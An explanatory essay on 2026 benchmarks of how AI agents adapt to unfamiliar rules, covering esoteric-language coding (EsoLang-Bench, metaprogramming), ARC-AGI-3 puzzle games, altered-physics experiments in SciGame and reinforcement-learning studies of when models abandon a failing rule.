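A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, can try out its answer and correct it, whereas a model answering a medical question gets no sign that it has missed the decisive symptom. Being able to do this made a very large difference in two rounds of tests in 2026, both in programming languages that almost nobody uses.

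EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, has 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, reversing a string or listing the divisors of a number. Models must solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges. A Befunge-98 program is a grid, and execution can move through it in any of four directions. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs are plays, in which "a big big cat" means 4 because each adjective doubles the value of the noun. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Unlambda has no variables. Models that solved every problem in Python solved between 0% and 11% of them in these languages.

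### Adding two digits in Brainfuck

Python can add two numbers in one line because addition is built into the language. Brainfuck has only a row of memory cells, each holding a value from 0 to 255, and a pointer that marks the current cell. This program for adding two digits uses all eight commands:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the first character into the current cell |
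| `>,` | Moves one cell to the right and reads the second character |
| `[<+>-]` | Until the second cell is 0, repeats: move left, add 1, move right, subtract 1 |
| `<.` | Moves back to the first cell and prints it as a character |

The loop empties the second cell into the first one unit at a time, which leaves the sum in the first cell. But if you type 23, the program prints the letter "e", because computers store "2" as 50 and "3" as 51, which add up to 101, the code for "e". Putting 48 minus signs before the final full stop fixes this, and the program prints 5. If you then type 57, it prints `<`, because 12 has two digits and the program can print only one character. A full solution has to read numbers of any length, handle minus signs in the input, keep each decimal digit in its own cell and carry from one cell to the next.

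The problem and the arithmetic are the same as in Python, but the familiar way of writing the program no longer works, so this is a structural change. It differs from swapping the knights and bishops because Brainfuck looks nothing like Python, so a model is unlikely to write Python out of habit. These tests therefore mainly measure how well an old skill carries over, and are a poor test of interference.

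In the March tests, models received documentation for each language and usually had to write the program in one go. Some versions of the test ran the program, returned the results and allowed up to five revisions. The best score with revisions was 11.2%, by GPT-5.2 in Befunge-98. Two coding agents did only slightly better, with a top score of 13.8% in Brainfuck. No model or agent solved a problem outside the easiest 20. OpenAI's agent Codex failed in ten attempts to write a Brainfuck program that adds two integers. The benchmark's makers concluded that no amount of iteration could make up for techniques missing from the training data.

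### The same problems three months later

That conclusion held only until June 2026, when Sharma, Thorat and Chopra reported much higher scores on the same problems in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Two of the three had built EsoLang-Bench. The team tested six coding agents in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter (the program that runs the code) was too slow.

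Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a single session per language and kept its files from one problem to the next. It had a reference card for the language and could run programs without limit. It could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and one of them had to pass all six hidden tests.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
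| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, missed one problem out of 320. When Sharma and colleagues repeated every test twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

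Newer models can't fully explain the improvement. An updated version of the original test included GPT-5.4 at the same setting, and neither it nor any other model wrote a correct Whitespace program. With files, an interpreter and repeated attempts, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems. The original score was a fair measure of what the model could write when it had to produce the program directly, but it was far too low as a measure of what the model could do in an unfamiliar language.

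### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck program, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. Their instructions didn't suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, the longest of them 115 characters. The fourth problem was adding two integers, which Codex had failed to solve. Opus submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python library and used it to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed every test. It reused the library on later problems. In an excerpt from a session with looser rules, Opus instead started with a generator, and its first version failed because it kept each number in a single cell.

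A generator like this automates the bookkeeping. Suppose the pointer is at cell 3 and the next step needs cell 40. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember both positions and type `>` exactly 37 times, and a mistake makes later commands act on the wrong cells. The Python library tracks the pointer, calculates the difference and prints the right number of symbols. It can also name cells and insert a working routine, such as one for carrying a digit, wherever a program needs it. When a program fails, the agent corrects the Python code and regenerates the Brainfuck.

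To test how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the unfamiliar code directly instead of writing programs to generate it. In Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The generators didn't have to be in Python. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

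The drop probably overstates the value of generators a little. To enforce the ban, the experimenters also took away the agents' access to the command line. Without it, an agent can't write scripts to produce test cases or check its answers, and such scripts would be useful even to someone writing Brainfuck by hand.

There is also no such experiment for Whitespace, where performance improved most dramatically. Sharma and colleagues say that Whitespace programs are often short enough to write directly. But they report in their appendix that editing invisible characters tends to corrupt them, and that the strong agents built a generator before the first problem. Generators may therefore have mattered at least as much for Whitespace.

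### Advice, helper code and more attempts

The weaker agents might not have thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus's successful session. The advice was to write a generator, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable routines and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In a second condition, the agents also received some working code, mostly Opus's. The table shows how many of the 80 problems they solved.

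| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone hardly helped the weaker agents, so they were missing more than the idea. With the code, Sonnet matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. The code included routines for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which are the hard part of many of the problems, though it contained no solutions. The agents that wrote it therefore deserve some of the credit for the higher scores. Haiku had the same code but still couldn't build working programs with it.

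The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only code in that condition was a small Befunge simulator, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64. Perhaps the simulator's source code made the rules clearer than the reference card did, or a simulator that an agent can modify is better for finding mistakes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither has much to do with generators.

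Sharma and colleagues also limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs of the interpreter per problem. More runs improved Opus's results in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but improved Sonnet's only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near the bottom regardless of how many runs it had. Extra runs help only if the agent can work out from a failure what to change.

Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so the stronger agent didn't succeed just by writing more. However, the agents chose how many tokens to use. The experimenters didn't vary the number, so the result doesn't show what Sonnet would have done with more.

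### Why the gaps between agents were so wide

The same six agents perform much more similarly on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. Sharma and colleagues compared the two benchmarks with another pair of common coding tests.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.0% | 79.6% | 6.6 points |
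| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 41.8% | 75.1% | 33.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition problems) | 41.2% | 84.7% | 43.5 points |
| EsoLang-Bench, four languages | 11.3% | 99.7% | 88.4 points |

The paper attributes the lowest EsoLang-Bench score to Kimi K2.5, but the score may belong to an older version, because the paper's list of settings gives the model's identifier as kimi-k2-thinking. Without Kimi, the spread on SWE-bench Verified is still 6.6 points, and the spread on EsoLang-Bench is still much larger, at 75.0 points.

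Sonnet and Opus are the clearest example, scoring 0.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 65 points apart in Brainfuck. Anyone choosing between them for work in an obscure language would have learned almost nothing from the SWE-bench scores.

However, the 65-point gap is a poor measure of the difference in ability, because the problems share a few obstacles, chiefly reading, storing and printing numbers. An agent that builds a good library for these early on can reuse it for dozens of problems that it would otherwise fail. The helper code brought Sonnet level with Opus, which suggests that most of the gap came from building this one library. The scores are also a less precise measure of adaptability than 80 problems would suggest, because the problems aren't independent chances to adapt.

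Some familiar tests also hid the differences between agents more than others. Terminal-Bench ranked the six agents in nearly the same order as EsoLang-Bench, and only adjacent agents swapped places. On LiveCodeBench, Haiku accounted for most of the spread, and the other five agents scored within 3.2 points of one another.

Differences between harnesses probably explain little of the gap between the strongest agents. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode, neither model's score fell by more than two problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. They didn't repeat this check with the weaker agents, which might depend more on their harness.

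All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and GPT-5.4's near-perfect score leaves little room for newer models to improve. The explanation for the scores also rests on experiments by a single team, mostly in two languages. It could be tested on the four other esoteric languages (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815) in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, which also compares prompting with coding agents.

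### Does translation count as adaptation?

The best agents arguably got around the unfamiliar language instead of learning it. They did about as much of the work as possible in Python, and when they had to write Brainfuck themselves, they solved only about a third of the problems.

But the generator only works if its author understands the new language. Each routine has to produce commands that do the right thing under Brainfuck's rules, and an error in a basic routine will spoil every program that uses it. The task was also harder than recognising tic-tac-toe in disguise, where every number corresponded to one square of the board. No Brainfuck command corresponds to Python's addition of whole numbers, so the agents had to build it from steps that add or subtract 1. Human programmers do something similar when they write a compiler, and few people would say that those programmers had avoided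 learning how the machine works.

The agents may have learned the approach in training rather than invented it. The models are closed, so outsiders can't check whether their training data included Brainfuck generators. Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in the public code they searched. But GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku did badly even when the advice spelled out the approach, so knowing about it was not enough for them.

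It seems fair to count this as adaptation, since the task was to produce working programs under new rules and the agents did. It's much weaker evidence that they could cope with a change in the problem itself. Translation preserves the old solution, which helps only while that solution is still right. If a problem asked for sums in base 9 and an agent overlooked the base, a flawless Brainfuck generator would still give 61 for 35 + 26 instead of 62. The agents also had written rules for each language and an interpreter that showed them what every program did.

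## Discovering rules that nobody has stated

An agent that isn't given the rules has to infer them from what happens when it acts. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with puzzle games set in wholly unfamiliar worlds, where the agent has no old method to fall back on. SciGame uses simulated physics experiments in a familiar world with an altered law, so the agent starts with plenty of relevant knowledge, but some of it is wrong.

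### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for comparing AI with human intelligence. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. AI models learn from their prompt only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and that they will see their own reply again on the next turn. They have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

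*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tried to make its games unfamiliar. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls.

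The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as how far it gets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

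This formula makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for a level. If it does this on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck, it has finished half the levels but scores only 7%.

### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two out of roughly ten people completed every level of each game. The testers were more than 450 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they tried and about 20 minutes to finish it.

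ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Some of the players who failed may have given up, since the median failed attempt lasted about six minutes.

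The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but a lucky early choice could then set the standard for everyone.) Matching the baseline on every level is therefore harder than matching a typical member of the public, who would often not finish the game. To score 100%, a system must finish every level, but the extra credit for fast levels can make up for a few slow ones. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level is therefore not quite right.

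### Plausible theories that were wrong

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their games to find out why.

The most common problem was that a model learned what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored zero.

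The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and wasted its moves testing Breakout's rules. Interference can therefore occur even in an unfamiliar world, because a model may apply the rules of something that only looks similar.

Sometimes a wrong theory worked for a while. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions, using the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. This is a bit like the chess players who stopped looking once they had found a good move, because winning the first level gave no sign that the theory was wrong. The game was hard for people too. Only three of ten finished it, and another three completed no levels.

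These descriptions are more useful as examples than as measurements. ARC Prize had AI coding tools compare the logs with written strategies and then checked the findings by hand, but it did not report how often each problem occurred. GPT-5.5's explanations also come from a separate run designed to make it describe its thinking, so it may have played differently in the official test.

### From 0.5% to 100%

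Scores rose quickly over the next few months. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with later models' scores on ARC Prize's standard harness, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
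| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one, where the model scored 81.2%.)

The jump from 30% in July to almost 100% in September is partly due to a change of harness. In the standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it writes in its reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November.

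OpenAI had already shown how much this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes turning on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of the painting game under official conditions, but with the features on, Sol finished all six levels.

A harness can also help by supplying human strategies, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Researchers built a harness around three of the public games and then tried it on others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about it. But he accepts general-purpose settings available to every user, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

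I think the provider adapter makes the comparison with people fairer than it might seem, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

With it, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while people cost about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

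Astra's results at different effort settings suggest that the main effect of the standard harness was to remove the model's memory. With the provider adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Switching reasoning off gave a higher score (35.2%) than low effort did, possibly because the model then reasoned in its visible reply, which it could keep.

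### The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote

In the standard harness, Astra kept notes in a shorthand that it invented for each game. In a game with extendable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning that it should lengthen the colour 8 mechanism, pull back the colour 10 mechanism and then shorten the first one again. Other notes listed which cell to click for each control, or recorded where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

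These notes connect the effect of an action to a plan, a connection Opus 4.7 failed to make with its container and paint. Astra went further in another setup, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and the guards' movements. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened. A check like this could expose a wrong theory even after a win, if the theory made a wrong prediction along the way.

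### Smaller models and familiar kinds of puzzle

Many smaller or cheaper models still score close to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.8% in October, Inkling 2 Small got 2.6% in November, and Meta's Muse Spark Open got 0.4%. They do much better on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the model is given worked examples of a rule and applies it to a new case. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on that test. The ability to infer a rule from well-chosen examples is evidently not enough when a model has to produce the examples itself, remember them and work out the goal.

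The right software can make up for some of this. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's interim contest in June with a small open model that wrote and ran Python as it played. In December, Tufa Labs won the main contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. However, contest entries can be built for this benchmark, so that score is weaker evidence of how a system would cope with another unfamiliar task.

The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did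 worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

That is consistent with training on the genre but doesn't prove it, and Ning's tests predate GPT-6. Whatever their training, the models had not seen the private games, so they had to discover the rules of each one. The scores are strong evidence that the best models can learn new puzzle games of this kind in fewer moves than people need, but weaker evidence of how they would do in unfamiliar worlds that don't resemble puzzle games, especially ones where the same action can have different results.

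### Familiar laws with a change

Experiments with altered laws of nature test the opposite situation, where the system knows a great deal about the world. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models simulated experiments based on 20 historical laws and 24 relations from recent papers. Each law had an original and an altered version, with the same measurements available in both.

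Coulomb's law, for example, gives the force between two electric charges $q_1$ and $q_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}.$$

Doubling the distance normally cuts the force to a quarter. One alteration replaces $r^2$ with $r$, so doubling the distance only halves it. The time a planet takes to go round the sun is normally proportional to the size of its orbit to the power 1.5, and an alteration changes that power to 1.

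The models worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no observations, only prior knowledge. In the second, they received four measurements chosen by the experimenters. In the third, they chose their own experiments, predicted each result under at least two hypotheses, and stopped when their confidence in one hypothesis was high enough.

Zhao and colleagues used two standards of success. Under the looser one, every prediction for a hidden set of inputs had to fall within a set tolerance. The strict one also required exactly the right formula. These are GPT-6 Astra's results when it had to find the law by itself:

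| Laws | Evidence | Original: accurate predictions | Altered: accurate predictions | Original: exact formula | Altered: exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | None | 56.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Historical | Four measurements | 100% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Historical | Own experiments | 100% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Recent | None | 23.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recent | Four measurements | 90.3% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 9.7% |
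| Recent | Own experiments | 100% | 98.6% | 19.4% | 16.7% |

Given four measurements, none of the nine models recovered the exact formula of any altered historical law. Even when Astra ran its own experiments, it recovered the exact formula in only one of 60 attempts. But its predictions were accurate in 95% of those attempts, so anyone looking only at the scores for exact formulas would badly underestimate what it had learned.

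### How much the exact formula matters

The strict standard partly tests how a model writes its answer. In a separate version of the task, the models received a formula combining the original and altered laws, and only had to decide which applied. For recent laws, Astra predicted accurately over 95% of the time after a single experiment, whether the law was original or altered. But by the end, only 48.6% of its answers for original laws and 44.4% for altered ones counted as exact. It could hardly have predicted so well from one experiment without using the right formula, so perhaps it rounded a constant or rewrote the expression in a way that failed the match.

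Astra's 16.7% on altered recent laws looks less poor given that it got only 44.4% when it had the formula. On the altered historical laws, 85% of its answers were exact when it had the formula, compared with 1.7% when it didn't, so the low score there can't be explained the same way. Astra was making good predictions without finding the law. Zhao and colleagues note that the stronger models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow a curve closely over the range of the experiments but may go badly wrong outside it.

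They also report a prediction score that gives partial credit. It is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{e}},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error divided by the tolerance. Perfect predictions score 1, and an average error equal to the tolerance scores 0.5. With four measurements, Astra averaged 0.999 on the original historical laws and 0.444 on the altered ones. For recent laws, the figures were 0.912 and 0.527. Its failures on altered laws were therefore often fairly close, though not close enough to be reliable.

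A convincing explanation did not guarantee good predictions. When GPT-5.6 Terra ran its own experiments on altered recent laws, its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1, but its predictions scored only 0.060. GPT-6 Astra graded the explanations, so this comparison also depends on how well it can grade another model's work.

Choosing their own experiments helped some models and hurt others. On the altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Sol made accurate predictions 36.1% of the time with four fixed measurements and 73.6% of the time with its own experiments. Terra fell from 30.6% to 5.6%. Terra also fell from 63.9% to 26.4% on the original laws, so its problem was probably experimenting in general rather than giving up familiar physics.

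### Old knowledge or harder laws?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' prior knowledge hurt them once a law had changed. The gap in scores between original and altered laws doesn't establish this, because prior knowledge also helps with the originals. Astra accurately predicted more than half of the original historical laws without any measurements. Losing that help would have lowered its score on the altered laws even if its prior knowledge did no harm there.

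The altered laws also seem harder in themselves. Suppose a system has no prior knowledge of electricity and fits a formula in which force depends on some power of each charge and some power of the distance. Four well-chosen measurements are enough to find the three powers and a constant. For the altered version, the benchmark lists a new power of distance, a further nonlinear transformation and an interaction between the two charges. If all of these apply together, as the list suggests, four measurements are no longer enough to determine the formula. A score of zero is then unsurprising, even for a system with no prior knowledge of Coulomb's law.

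Results with more data support the same conclusion, at least for Astra. When it could run as many experiments as it wanted, its accuracy on recent laws was 98.6% for altered versions and 100% for originals. Even under the strict standard, the gap was small, with 12 successes in 72 attempts on altered versions and 14 in 72 on originals. Astra did need more experiments for the altered laws, with most successes coming after nine to 64, compared with three to six for the originals. Either old beliefs or more complicated formulas could have slowed it down.

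The version with both formulas supplied is a better test of priors, because the models don't have to invent a formula. The table shows how often they predicted accurately after four fixed measurements.

| Model | Historical: original | Historical: altered | Recent: original | Recent: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
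| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

Astra followed the evidence in every historical case. The other four models did much worse when the altered law was true, although they had both formulas and the same number of measurements. Their performance also dropped more for historical laws, which they would have known well, than for laws from recent papers, which is consistent with old knowledge interfering.

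The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two collections use different kinds of alteration and the models started with lower scores on the recent laws. DeepSeek lost about 40% of its original score in both collections, so for this model the pattern disappears when losses are measured as a proportion of the original score. The altered formulas may also be harder to calculate with. Still, priors probably explain some of the weaker models' failures, while Astra seems to have mainly needed more data. Tests with altered laws that are no more complicated than the originals would give clearer evidence.

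Three other benchmarks also use altered laws, but their designs make them poor checks on this explanation. NewtonBench, whose method of altering laws Zhao and colleagues adopted, and DiscoverPhysics let agents run experiments. Neither compares the same task with and without candidate formulas, the comparison that separates choosing a law from inventing one. SciLaws-Bench has real and "parallel" worlds but uses different observations and scoring in each, so a lower score in the parallel world could come from those differences rather than from the altered law.

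In SciGame, each law also stays the same for the whole task, so an agent never has to doubt a rule that its own experiments have just confirmed, though it may have to doubt what it learned in training.

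## How systems abandon an old rule

Sometimes a rule works many times and then stops working without warning. The first sign is usually a failure, but failures also happen by chance. Dropping a rule after every failure means discarding good rules, but a system that never drops its rule can't adapt to a real change.

### How many failures are enough?

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with a puzzle in which the player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. In 95% of games the lock is normal, so the key opens it four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. In the other 5% the lock has changed, so the key never works but the hammer does. Every failure looks the same to the player.

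Imagine 1,000 of these games in which the player keeps trying the key:

| Failures so far | Changed locks still closed | Normal locks still closed | Chance that the lock has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| 2 | 50 | 38 | 57% |
| 3 | 50 | about 8 | 87% |

The changed locks never open, while each attempt leaves only a fifth of the normal ones closed. If $\nu$ is the chance of a change before any failures, the chance after $k$ failures is

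$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

Suppose the player has one attempt left. The hammer will work with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ passes about 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. The threshold is below one half because the key might fail again even if the lock is normal.

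How long the player should persist depends on these probabilities. If 30% of locks had changed, a single failure would raise the chance that the lock had changed to 68%, and the player should switch immediately. If only 5% had changed but the key failed half the time by bad luck, the player should try it four times before switching. You therefore can't tell whether repeating a failed action is a bad habit without knowing how often the action fails for other reasons.

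### What reinforcement learning reinforced

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games of this kind, which also included other obstacles and tools. A scripted player produced the games. It had the probabilities but hedged, so after two failures it chose the hammer only 57% of the time, although choosing it every time would have been best. The models learned to hedge in almost exactly the same way.

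The next step was reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting out of the room in time. This might have made the models more stubborn, because most of the rewarded games were ones in which the key had worked. Instead, their choices moved towards the better tool in both directions:

| Chance of a change before any failures | Failures so far | Better choice | Chose the hammer before reinforcement learning | Chose it afterwards |
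|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

These models already tried the hammer fairly often at the right moment. To make that rarer, the researchers replaced most of the games with games by a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. When switches after two failures made up one in every 23 decisions, the models learned to switch in 21 of 30 training runs. When they made up one in every 232 decisions or fewer, the models learned to switch in none of 90 runs. Those models became more rigid, and their already small chance of trying the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. They kept earning rewards with the key but hardly ever tried the hammer, so they rarely earned rewards with it.

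The model usually learned to switch for either all nine of the rules tested or none of them. Of 210 runs, it learned to switch for all nine in 53, for none in 138, and for some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its chance of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something general, such as "if the usual tool fails, try the other one".

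A general rule like this can make adaptation much faster. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tests for a similar shortcut in people and language models. Players learn whether to answer left or right to each of four made-up words, and then the answers reverse without notice. A player who knows that the answers reverse together can change all four after a single failure, instead of relearning each one separately. The paper reports that people and models behaved alike.

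### Why about 35 successful groups were needed

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. A group can therefore teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does this with probability $q$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such success with probability

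$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

Before training began, the researchers could calculate the expected number of successful groups in a run by adding up these probabilities over all its groups. A run's chance of learning to switch was about 10% when this number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and about 90% when it was 80.

The count explains why runs with larger groups learned to switch less often. With a standard 102,400 attempts per run, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Groups of four cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of which have a changed lock. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, about 20 of which have a changed lock, so the run can't get near 35 successful groups however often the model tries the hammer. When the 400 problems were shown eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch.

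Some of the rigid models had not trained for long enough. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none of the 90 earlier runs had learned. The prediction based on the count was 15.1 runs.

The number 35 shouldn't be taken as a general constant. A lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold, and the models had only 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They also used an artificial language of only 108 words. The idea behind the count is more likely to apply to other systems than the number itself, because any method that learns only from its own successes needs to have some first.

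Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at individual decisions by OLMo-3-7B, a much larger open model with ordinary pretraining. After one failure, its final version switched tools less often when the link between obstacle and tool was strong (74% of the time) than when it was weak (95%). But the prompt said that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. With one attempt left, switching after a single failure is the better choice only if at least 14% of rules have changed, so the model may have switched too readily. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to try reinforcement learning on it.

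### Agents that answer too early

An agent also has to keep looking long enough to see that the rule has changed. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* with a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it, a task psychologists designed for children. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to work out which of five objects mattered and whether the machine needed all of those or just one. At first, the machine might need objects A and B together. After a set number of activations (three in the main early tests), the rule changed without notice so that C alone worked.

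The agent could answer at any point, so its episodes fell into three groups. If it answered before the change, the old rule was still right. If it answered after exactly three activations, its answer was wrong because the third activation had just triggered the change. The researchers counted an episode as a test of reasoning about the new rule only if the agent activated the machine again after that.

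The model on its own got 96 of 110 episodes right. Of its 14 errors, 12 came after exactly three activations. It was right in 79 of the 81 episodes that counted as tests of reasoning, so most of its errors came from when it stopped rather than what it concluded about the new rule.

In a harder version, the new rule required C, D and E together. The researchers compared the model alone with two more elaborate harnesses. One gave it a plan for exploring, testing combinations and checking its answer. The other added a smaller model to monitor for signs that a previously successful rule had stopped working and alert the agent when it found them.

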